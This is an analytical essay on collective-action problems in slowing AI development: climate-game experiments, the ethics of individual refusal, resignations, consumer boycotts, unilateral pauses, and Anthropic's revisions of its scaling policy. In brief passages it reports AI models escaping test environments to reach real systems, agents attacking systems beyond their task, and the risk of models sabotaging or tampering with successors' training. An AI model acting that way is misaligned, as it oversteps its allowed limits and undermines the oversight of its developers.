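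In the second row, the other six groups each had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. All the groups in the third and fourth rows suffered the loss. In the last row, one group had a 7% chance of avoiding it and the others had none.

The collapse between the second and third rows occurs where theory predicts. Suppose the group is buying just enough chips to be completely safe. A student who buys one fewer €1 chip saves €0.95, because the chip would have earned them €0.05. If the range is 10 chips wide, buying one fewer adds a 10% chance of losing €15, an expected cost of €1.50, so the chip is worth buying. If the range is 20 chips wide, it adds only a 5% chance, an expected cost of €0.75, so the student saves money by not buying the chip. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when the range is wider than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips, although the group as a whole would still do better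 by buying enough chips for the worst case.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups still cooperated when they did not know how large the loss would be, but cooperation collapsed when they did not know the threshold that would trigger it. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, every group succeeded when it knew the threshold, and uncertainty did the most harm when players did not know how likely each possible threshold was.

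### How far the climate results apply to AI

AI developers are closest to that last case. Nobody knows how capable a system would have to be to become too dangerous to control, or how to assign probabilities to the possible levels. Fudenberg and Koh's model has firms adjust their pace to a known threshold, so it leaves out the kind of uncertainty that did the most damage in these experiments.

Better tests of AI systems could narrow the range, but this might not help until the range is small. Barrett and Dannenberg's students did no better at avoiding the loss when the range shrank from 100 chips to 20, but much better when it shrank to 10. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) finds that warning signs can prompt groups to act, but that groups may need other mechanisms too to stay below the threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg point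 out that warnings can be false or come too late to act on.

The dividing line moves outwards as the loss grows, which is a reason for more optimism. If students stood to lose €100 instead of €15, the line would be at about 105 chips, and full cooperation would be an equilibrium even in the widest range. The loss from an AI catastrophe could easily be that large relative to the cost of caution. But a company that counts only its own lost profits would see a much smaller loss than society does, and the experiment did not test whether people facing higher stakes would cooperate as the formula predicts.

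Competition makes cooperation harder in AI than in the climate experiments. A student who buys fewer chips saves a little money but takes nothing from the others, while an AI company that skips precautions may also take its rivals' customers. The race experiment has a prize for winning and the climate experiments have a shared loss, but none of them has both. An experiment with both would be a closer test of the AI problem, and people would probably find it harder to cooperate in it than in the climate games.

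Climate framing doesn't seem essential to these experiments. *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization* (2020) repeated the Milinski game without mentioning the climate. In some groups, from the eighth round onwards, a die decided whether the game continued. Not knowing the deadline made players more likely to respond to what others gave, but also polarised them. AI developers don't know their deadline either, so early moves may matter more to them than in a race with a fixed end.

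*Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* also found that groups did better when members signalled early that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly. But a promise alone may not be enough. In Barrett and Dannenberg's widest range, fewer than one student in five kept their pledge, so an AI company that wants its rivals to believe it will slow down may have to start slowing down before they do.

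## Whether one person's refusal makes a difference

A company that slows down is visible to its few rivals, but a researcher or customer is one of thousands and may doubt that anyone would notice their refusal. The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*, described a chemist, George, in this position. George has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife's job puts a strain on a family with small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical weapons. George says he opposes chemical warfare, and the older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if he refuses, the post will go to someone likely to pursue the research "with greater zeal".

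### The argument step by step

The older chemist's case rests on four claims:

1. If I refuse, someone else will do the work.
2. That person will do at least as much harm as I would have done.
3. So my refusal won't make the outcome any better.
4. An act is wrong only if an alternative would have led to a better outcome.

If all four are true, George does nothing wrong by taking the job. The fourth claim is a form of consequentialism, the view that only results make acts right or wrong. In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, Glover (1975) points out that the same reasoning would excuse a hired killer or a police torturer, since someone else would always do the job. Few people would accept the reasoning in those cases, but Glover thinks it is hard to refute for anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences.

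Glover distinguishes the argument that "someone else will do it" from the argument that "one person can't change anything". The first applies to a researcher who declines a job at an AI company, because the company can offer the job to someone else. The second applies to a user who cancels a subscription, because a company with a billion users hardly depends on one of them, even if nobody takes that user's place. An employee who resigns is somewhere in between, because the company can hire a successor, but the successor may need months to learn what the employee knew.

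### What a substitute replaces

Replaceability, the extent to which someone else would do what a person declines to do, comes in degrees. Suppose a researcher would add 100 units a year to a company's work on AI capabilities, and the next-best candidate would add 90. Refusing the job removes only 10 units from that company. But the substitute also gives up whatever they would have done otherwise. If they would have contributed 90 units wherever they worked, the total effect of the refusal depends on where they come from:

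| Where the substitute would have worked | Change in capabilities work | Change in safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Outside AI | −10 | 0 |
| At a rival, in a post that then stays empty | −100 | 0 |
| In AI safety research | −10 | −90 |

In the middle row, refusal removes a full researcher's work from the field. If the rival fills its vacancy with an outsider who is 90% as good, the total loss shrinks to 19 units. Refusal therefore slows AI most when skilled people are scarce everywhere, and least when companies can easily recruit from other industries. In the bottom row, refusal probably does more harm than good, unless the person who refused goes into safety research and makes up for the loss.

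Replaceability can also exceed 100%. If George would do 100 units of work and his zealous substitute would do 120, George's refusal speeds up the research. So he might consider taking the job and working slowly. Glover discusses a scientist who does just enough to avoid being fired, and warns that someone who lies at work every day will find it hard to stay honest elsewhere. Such a scientist would also look like a hypocrite when campaigning against weapons research.

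People who refuse because of the danger are, on average, more cautious than those who accept. Suppose 40 of a company's 100 employees would object to an unsafe release. If 20 of them resign, and the company replaces them from a pool in which one person in ten would object, 22 objectors remain. The company works almost as fast as before, but it has lost almost half of its internal opposition. This selection effect matters more if the objectors had influence at the company.

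### The chance of being pivotal

Refusals may also have no effect until there are enough of them. Suppose 1,000 researchers are qualified to work on a project, and the company has to delay it by a year if at least 200 refuse. One person's refusal is then pivotal, meaning that the result would have been different without it, only if exactly 199 of the other 999 refuse. The chance of this depends on what the person believes about the others:

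| Belief about the other 999 | Chance of being pivotal |
|---|---|
| Every number of refusers from 0 to 999 is equally likely | 1 in 1,000 |
| Each refuses independently with a chance of 10% | About 3 in a billion trillion |
| Each refuses independently with a chance of 15% | About 1 in 200,000 |
| Each refuses independently with a chance of 20% | About 1 in 32 |

If each person has a 10% chance of refusing, about 100 people will refuse, give or take about 10, and a total near 200 is practically impossible. At 20%, the expected number of refusals is almost exactly at the threshold.

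Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that even a tiny chance of making a difference can be a strong reason to act if enough is at stake. Suppose a year's delay would lower the chance of a disaster that kills 8 billion people by 0.01 percentage points. The delay would save 800,000 lives in expectation. If turning down a job had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing that delay, it would save 800 lives in expectation, which is a powerful reason to refuse. With the belief in the second row, the same refusal would save practically no lives in expectation.

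In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) extends Parfit's reasoning to shopping, asking whether one shopper who doesn't buy a chicken affects how many chickens farmers raise. Suppose the shop orders another 25 chickens each time it has sold 25. Most purchases don't trigger an order, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 birds, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is one more chicken ordered.

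This reply is stronger than the second row of the table suggests. The chance is that small only if a researcher is certain that each of the others has a 10% chance of refusing and that they decide independently. If the researcher thinks everyone has the same chance of refusing but has no idea what it is, the chance of being pivotal is again 1 in 1,000. If the researcher is 95% sure of the 10% figure and otherwise has no idea, it is 1 in 20,000. The threshold may also be uncertain. If each number of refusals from 1 to 1,000 is equally likely to be the one that forces a delay, the chance of being pivotal is 1 in 1,000 however many others refuse.

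The philosopher Mark Budolfson objects that people often know enough to rule out odds that good. Shops throw away unsold meat and suppliers keep stock, so a small drop in sales may not change how much is ordered from farms. A shopper's chance of triggering a smaller order could then be far below 1 in 25, and the expected effect far below one chicken. Similarly, if an AI company turns away hundreds of good applicants, the first few hundred refusals would only reduce the number it turns away. The objection may not apply to a job that only a handful of people can do, even if the company has plenty of applicants in general.

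In a 2011 reply to Kagan, Julia Nefsky questions whether there is always a trigger. Kagan describes thousands of factories that darken the sky, each adding too little for anyone to see. He argues that at some point one more contribution must make a difference to someone, so each factory has some chance of making that difference. Nefsky replies that a boundary as vague as the one between a clear sky and a gloomy one may have no such point. Her objection probably matters less for AI projects, because a three-hour delay is still a delay, even if nobody notices it. Nefsky also thinks a person can help bring about a result without being pivotal, as long as the result could still fail for lack of such help.

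Glover counts each person's share of harms that build up gradually. He imagines 100 armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, although the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager. Kagan argues that consequentialists can't divide harm this way, because being part of a group that does harm doesn't mean that your own act made anything worse. Glover himself doesn't apply this method to sharp thresholds such as elections, where a vote that doesn't change the winner has no direct effect on the result.

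### Reasons that don't depend on the outcome

Other philosophers reject the fourth claim, that an act is wrong only if an alternative would have led to a better outcome. Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), argues that people are accountable for a harm when they intentionally take part in the joint action that causes it, even if it would have happened without them. In the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, one of his examples, so many airmen took part that the city would still have burned if any one of them had refused, but Kutz holds each of them accountable. By the same reasoning, a researcher who knowingly helps a company develop an AI system recklessly shares responsibility for what the system does. It is less clear how far this extends to a customer, who pays for the company's work but may not intend to advance it.

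Williams appeals to integrity. He thinks consequentialism leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. George's opposition to chemical warfare is part of who he is, and he can't treat it as just one more feeling to weigh against a salary.

Glover calls a related idea the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's line that the lie may come into the world, and even dominate it, but not through me. He objects that other people may be harmed so that we can keep our own hands clean. In another of Williams's cases, a captain is about to have twenty prisoners shot, but offers to free nineteen if a visitor called Jim shoots one. If Jim refuses in order to protect his integrity, nineteen people die whom he could have saved. A safety researcher who refuses on principle to join an AI company could face a milder version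 of this choice if her work there would have prevented an accident.

Fairness is a further reason to refuse. Juvshik notes that philosophers tend to think free riding is wrong because free riders don't reciprocate others' contributions. If colleagues have turned down a highly paid job for everyone's safety, a researcher who takes it benefits from their sacrifice without making one. Glover accepts this kind of complaint only when one person's absence makes things harder for the others. If someone stops pushing a car uphill, the others have to push harder, but nobody finds it harder to vote because a neighbour stayed at home. Pomona College's notes on his essay (2021) reply that unfairness may be bad even when it burdens nobody. In either case, the argument depends on others actually refusing, because a researcher whose colleagues have all accepted isn't taking advantage of them.

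Glover, drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, thinks that asking "What if everyone did that?" adds less than it seems to. If we describe George's act fully, as taking a job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take, everyone could do the same without making the result any worse. If we leave out what others will do, following the test can be disastrous. A country might disarm because the world would be better if every country did, and then be destroyed because it was the only one that had.

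Complicity, integrity and fairness can make it right to refuse even if someone else immediately takes the job. But a person who refuses for these reasons alone should expect the risk to stay about the same, and still has to decide what, if anything, to do about it.

### Resignation as a signal

A refusal can also influence people who hear about it. Glover thinks that a scientist who turns down weapons work on principle makes such work slightly less respectable among colleagues. The effect can grow if each refusal makes the next more likely, which he calls a spiral. If each resignation leads to an average of 0.5 more, one resignation results in a total of two, including the first. If each leads to 0.9 more, the total is ten.

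Glover admits that nobody can predict where a spiral will start, and that a famous person such as Bertrand Russell has far more influence than an unknown scientist. Williams doubts that George would influence anyone, because his choice isn't public enough and other chemists have probably already made up their minds.

Early in September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026), he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires most of its general abilities. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that Senator Bernie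 Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. By about a week later, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI had all called for slower development.

Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, write that this consensus "came after" the resignation. That describes the order of events, and the consensus had other possible causes. During the summer, models at both companies had broken out of their test environments and gained access to real computer systems. Both companies had paused some of their work in response, and employees across the industry had already signed their July letter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, may well have begun the long essay presenting his proposals, which included several levels of international agreement, before Coxon resigned.

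Earlier resignations help somewhat to separate these causes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, notes that several researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings over the past few years. None of those departures led to a comparable agreement among executives, so a resignation is probably not enough by itself. This time, the recent incidents made the warning easier to believe, and two senior Anthropic employees publicly supported it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Coxon may have had more effect on when the executives spoke and how many people listened than on what the executives believed.

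Hubinger and Samuel Marks, the other employee, sent much the same signal without leaving. That weakens the case for resigning, although their posts might have attracted little attention if Coxon hadn't resigned first. Marks also wrote that people at AI companies worry more the more senior they are, but that commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals keep the companies building. If he is right, concern among senior staff has not been enough to slow development, and the numbers above may overstate the harm from the selection effect.

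Coxon was probably at least partly replaceable as a pretraining researcher. Any larger effect he had came from the publicity. Someone who leaves quietly for another industry gives up that effect. The next person to resign publicly may also get less attention for the same warning.

### Consumer boycotts in 2026

The largest test of consumer refusal began at the end of February 2026. According to *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and OpenAI took its place on a contract worth up to $200 million. Angry users then boycotted ChatGPT to show that it could be replaced, as Anthropic had been.

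Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, gives figures from the analytics company Sensor Tower. Almost four times as many Americans uninstalled ChatGPT on Saturday 28 February as on the day before. Two days later, Anthropic's chatbot Claude had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. But most users stayed. ChatGPT's daily US users fell 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but were only 2% below the previous week, so much of the drop may have been an ordinary weekend dip.

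OpenAI kept the contract but made a concession. eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "we shouldn't have rushed" the deal, and announced plans to amend the contract and rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens. The concession came soon after the backlash, but the timing doesn't show whether Altman was responding to lost customers or to bad publicity in general.

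The boycott's longer-term effects are harder to trace. QuitGPT, the campaign behind it, says 4 million people joined. *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half* (Pearl, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's share of the AI assistant market had fallen from more than 50% to 46.4% by the end of May. But OpenAI had also started showing advertisements in ChatGPT, and Google's Gemini had grown to 27.7% of the market. Claude gained paying subscribers in record numbers, which BusinessGhana's *Claude subscriptions are rising* attributes partly to Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements and its coding tool. Meanwhile, ChatGPT's monthly users had grown by 62% in a year. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) put the total at over a billion.

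Normal customer turnover also makes the effect of a boycott hard to see. *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports a study of US card payments, which found that the four major providers keep only 20% to 45% of their paying customers for a year. At those rates, more than half of subscribers would leave within a year even without a boycott. Switching peaks around major model releases.

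Most people who leave one chatbot have another to go to. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) reports on a Harvard study which found that consumers increasingly treat ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as close substitutes, and are much more loyal to AI than to any one provider. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 237 chatbot users and found that only 17.6% used a single platform. If ten people cancel a $20 monthly subscription and nine of them buy one at the same price from a rival, the boycotted company loses $200 a month but the industry loses only $20.

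A boycott is therefore better suited to changing one company's policy than to slowing AI as a whole. It could still reduce the risk indirectly if customers consistently moved to safer companies, because those companies would then lose less by holding back. But customers would need to know which companies were safer. This boycott was also about military use, so it is weak evidence that customers would leave a company for developing AI too fast.

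The campaign site Resist and Unsubscribe repeats QuitGPT's claim that the most effective boycotts in history were narrow and easy. Leaving ChatGPT was easy because its rivals offered nearly the same service. Giving up AI altogether would deny revenue to every developer, but it is much harder for people who rely on AI at work. It would also remove less revenue than the number of users suggests, since only 2.9% of US consumers in the card data were paying for any of the four major services. These data exclude business customers, whose employees often can't cancel the contract themselves.

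## Whether one company's restraint makes a difference

A leading AI company has more power over the pace of development than any of its employees or customers, because nobody can replace it immediately. But a unilateral pause, in which one developer halts regardless of what others do, gives its rivals time to catch up.

### How long a lone pause delays the frontier

Suppose the leading developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for six months. The rival continues at its usual speed, catches up after three months, and advances the frontier for the next three. At the end of the pause, the most capable AI is three months behind where it would otherwise have been. A year's pause would still delay the frontier by only three months, and would leave the former leader nine months behind its rival.

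As long as the rival keeps to its usual speed, the delay can't exceed the lead. But the pause may change that speed:

| Rival's speed during the pause | Frontier's progress in six months | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Half the usual speed | None | 6 months |
| Three quarters of the usual speed | 1.5 months' worth | 4.5 months |
| Usual speed | 3 months' worth | 3 months |
| 1.5 times the usual speed | 6 months' worth | None |

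When the leading AI company holds back, a rival slows down too if it relied on the leader's published methods or on distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The rival may also choose to slow down once the leader stops pulling away. But it speeds up if the leader's customers, investors and engineers move to it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on making AI systems behave as intended. A three-month lead is at most a quarter of that time. He also thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. If he is right, the timing of a pause matters as well as its length, since a company can use up its lead only once.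 In Gan's illustrative case, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of the race, so a company that still had a three-month lead would find it most useful just before then.

### Speed, deployment and publishing

So far, restraint has meant waiting to train more capable models. A company can also show restraint by building a model without releasing it, or by keeping its research private.

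Restraint in deploying a model mainly prevents misuse. Anthropic's June 2026 post *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious software vulnerabilities within weeks. Attackers could use such a model too, so limiting access gives defenders time to fix the flaws, at least until a rival releases something comparable.

A model that a company withholds from release can still speed up the company's own work. Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Withholding a model also doesn't stop it from sabotaging its developer. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), this risk will probably arise first inside AI companies, where a model might tamper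 with the training of its successors.

A company can slow its rivals by publishing less of its research. If withholding research slows a rival to three quarters of its previous speed, the six-month pause in the table delays the frontier by another month and a half. But keeping safety methods secret would leave rivals' systems more dangerous. Some methods make a model both safer and more useful, so a company can't always help rivals make their models safer without also making them more useful.

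### When one exception is enough

In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each resident builds the sea wall along their own land. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so a resident who builds higher than the neighbours gains nothing from the extra height. Hirshleifer called this kind of protection a weakest-link good because the smallest contribution determines how much everyone gets.

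Preventing the misuse of AI is often a weakest-link good. If four of five equally capable chatbots refuse to help with a biological weapon, an attacker can use the fifth. Accidents are different because any company's systems can cause one, so a company that makes its own systems safer reduces the total risk even if its rivals do nothing.

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a related problem that can arise even among people who all want the best for everyone. Suppose several developers could each build a system that would affect the whole world, and each estimates whether building it would do more good than harm. Some will overestimate the good. If each acts on its own estimate, the most optimistic developer may build the system even when the average estimate is that it would do more harm than good.

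The chance of this grows quickly with the number of developers. If each of *n* developers independently goes ahead with a chance of 10%, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, shown in the second column:

| Able developers | Independent decisions | Partly shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 34% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% |

Real developers' decisions are correlated, because they read the same research, hire from one another and watch the same accidents. In the third column, there is an even chance that the shared evidence is alarming enough to stop everyone, and otherwise each developer has a 20% chance of going ahead. Each developer's overall chance of going ahead is still 10%, but the chance that at least one does can never exceed 50%. If they all made the same decision every time, that chance would stay at 10% however many developers there were.

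One developer's restraint can make the prize more tempting to its rivals, so someone may step in whenever the others hold back. Ten developers could each go ahead only 10% of the time, but on different occasions, so that one of them always did. The chance that someone goes ahead also grows over time. If five developers each have a 10% chance of going ahead every year, independent of one another and of earlier years, there is a 79% chance that at least one does so within three years.

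If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 65%. If one company rules out going ahead, that chance falls only to 61%. If the company instead kept its own 10% chance but persuaded the other nine to halve theirs, the chance would fall to 43%. A company's influence on its rivals can therefore matter much more than its own restraint.

### The case for taking part

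Anthropic's strategy depends on influencing other companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls it a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company makes caution an advantage and so leads its competitors to be more careful. Other companies can adopt the safety methods it publishes, and its reports on risk help the public oversee the industry. Competition for staff adds pressure. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

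The best evidence that one company's restraint can influence others is the spread of safety frameworks. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards as its models became more capable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. These frameworks also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic's example was not the only cause, since governments were also asking for such frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish them.

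Anthropic (2026), explaining its 2026 revision of the policy, reports mixed results. Some companies also copied its filters against biological weapons. Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a dangerous level of capability, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. That mostly failed because the tests were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies finished. The practices that spread, publishing plans and adding filters, burden a company far less than a pause would.

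### The case against

Amodei concedes that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The harm a careful company does by joining the race could therefore outweigh the good it does by setting an example.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if the careful company stays out. If it enters, it has a 30% chance of winning, and its AI would carry a risk of only 10%. Entering then lowers the total risk only if a rival's AI, built under the added competition, would carry a risk below about 24%. In most of the racing models, more competitors mean more danger, though Polborn finds the opposite once there are at least two. If the careful company's example made its rivals safer, entering would clearly be better, so the argument depends on whether its example or its competition affects rivals more.

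Any company can argue that it should stay in the race because its rivals would be less careful. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he described its staff as "locked in a race to get there first" (Fortune, 2026). He said they understood the risks but believed that no rival would act as responsibly as they would. If several companies each believe they are the most careful, at most one is right, but all of them have a reason to hurry.

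A company that keeps competing also needs money and computing power, and it has to keep its commitments despite pressure to keep up with competitors. Anthropic's pause commitment is the best-documented example of how this pressure can affect a commitment.

### How Anthropic changed its pause policy

Anthropic's original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fall behind. But Williams and Freund explain that this version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from 2024, widened the exception, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

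Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pause commitment. Anthropic attributed the change to a "collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen, so it gave up the commitment in anticipation, before competition had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind.

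Anthropic also argued that one company can't provide some of the safeguards by itself. It cited a RAND report that described its own highest security standard for AI models as "currently not possible". This is a good reason to doubt that a company could keep developing AI safely, but a poor reason to drop a pause commitment, because the old policy prescribed a pause when the company could not put adequate safeguards in place.

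A better argument is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had passed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund note that this incentive could have misled the public about the risk.

Version 3.0 kept two commitments to delay, both for what it calls "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one:

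- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

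The first commitment closely matches the calculation for a company pausing alone, because Anthropic would use its lead to work on safety and then stop waiting. Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless rival, where Anthropic would lose the most by pausing and where the danger is greatest in many of the racing models. Anthropic has kept revising the policy and lists version 3.3 as taking effect on 26 May.

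The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought the company had broken its commitments with version 3.0. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, thought Anthropic's policy had focused on future catastrophes from the start and neglected the harm that chatbots do now, which a pause commitment would not have fixed.

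Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever have paused, and preferred an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also pointed out that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard and had promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. But they saw a real loss, because a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and might have pushed others to act. They thought a report in which Anthropic called the risk unacceptable but defended releasing the model would get much less attention. They worried too that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

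### Whether a lone pause only changes who leads

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic proposed a coordinated pause but argued against pausing alone. According to Quartz, the company said that a halt by one developer would change who leads without creating the wider deliberation needed now. Anthropic also warned, The Irish Times (2026) reported, that a unilateral or poorly coordinated slowdown could make the world less safe if less cautious developers kept going.

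A company that pauses for a long time would probably lose its lead, but a short pause need not have that effect. A company with a three-month lead can pause for two months, delay the frontier by two months and still be ahead, provided that its rival doesn't speed up. A pause might also influence others. Williams and Freund thought that one by Anthropic might have pushed others to act, and a leading company that gave up revenue because it feared its own product would probably get governments' attention. There is no precedent from which to estimate how much.

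Anthropic also had financial reasons to reject a lone pause. It had just raised $65 billion and, in the week of the post, had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. These interests don't make its argument wrong, but they are a reason to judge the argument on its merits.

By September, Amodei was arguing that companies had to slow down. AI was increasingly building its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The one step Anthropic took alone was to promise outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. This access would let others verify a slowdown, but it doesn't slow Anthropic down by itself.

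### The November statement and the company's replies

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories said that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". They accused it of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build such AI first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. They also said it had "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". The statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

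Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signatories included safety researchers, open-source advocates and people who want AI built as fast as possible. Christopher Kutz, the philosopher whose account of complicity applies to people who join harmful projects, also signed. Such a broad group can agree that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match its image without agreeing on what the company should do instead. Some would want it to stop, and others would presumably object to a slowdown by anyone.

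The signatories' charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges is fair with regard to future safeguards. "Quietly" is harder to defend, because Anthropic published the new policy and explained what it had changed and why. The signatories also describe Anthropic's rivals as racing, so their statement is compatible with Anthropic being safer than its competitors, though that would not settle whether the world would be safer without Anthropic.

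In his November essay, Amodei defends Anthropic against similar criticism. He denies that a race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He accepts that Anthropic has made many mistakes but thinks its record supports the strategy. He writes that it has repeatedly given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead. He also proposes laws that would require audits and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. These laws would restrict Anthropic too, although a company can still gain from rules that its rivals find harder to follow.

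Amodei still says that halting AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. This promise is weaker than the one from 2023 because he specifies no test that would trigger it.

### When one company's restraint reduces the risk

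The length of a leading developer's pause matters most when its closest rival is less careful. Suppose the leader is four months from finishing a system with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a rival three months behind would build one with a 20% chance. Suppose also that only the first system finished poses a risk. If the leader pauses for two months and uses the time for safety work that halves its system's risk, it still finishes first and the chance of catastrophe falls to 5%. If it pauses for six months, the rival finishes first and the chance rises to 20%.

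A six-month pause could still reduce the risk if the leader shared its safety work and the rival used it to bring its own risk below 10%, the risk the leader would have run without pausing. A long pause therefore makes more sense for a company whose rivals are nearly as careful as it is or are willing to learn from it. If the danger comes from misuse, rivals would also need to adopt the safeguards before releasing comparable models, since an attacker needs only one unprotected model.

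A company's restraint can also influence its rivals if they can see it. In a stag hunt, a company that lets evaluators confirm it has slowed down could give a rival enough confidence to slow down too, but in a prisoner's dilemma the rival would still race.

If the company in second place pauses, it can give the leader room to be careful, though it can't delay the frontier. In the one-shot model of Armstrong and colleagues, when companies consider losing to a rival as bad as a disaster, a rival that falls back far enough to double the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 reduces the risk of disaster from 80% to 60%. This works only if the leader notices the larger gap and no third company is close enough to fill it.

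## Conditional commitments to slow down together

A company that pauses alone may lose its lead to a rival that keeps going. A conditional commitment is a promise to slow down if named others do too or if a stated condition is met. It limits that risk because the company only has to hold back when its rivals do.

### How the promise changes the game

Take the prisoner's dilemma in which joint restraint is worth 25 to each developer, joint racing 0, racing alone 100 and holding back alone −50. Suppose the developers can first sign a binding promise to hold back if the other signs too. If either refuses, both race:

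| | B signs | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A signs** | 25 each | 0 each |
| **A refuses** | 0 each | 0 each |

Signing never leaves A worse off than refusing, and it leaves A better off if B also signs. A no longer risks getting −50 by slowing down while B races, and is no longer tempted by the 100 it could get by racing while B slows down.

Both numbers come back if a developer can break the promise in secret. Suppose the pact lasts two years, the payoffs build up evenly over that time, and one developer cheats from the first day. The other goes back to racing as soon as it finds out:

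| Time until discovery | Cheater gets | Betrayed developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4 | −2 |
| 6 months | 25 | −12.5 |
| 12 months | 50 | −25 |
| Never discovered | 100 | −50 |

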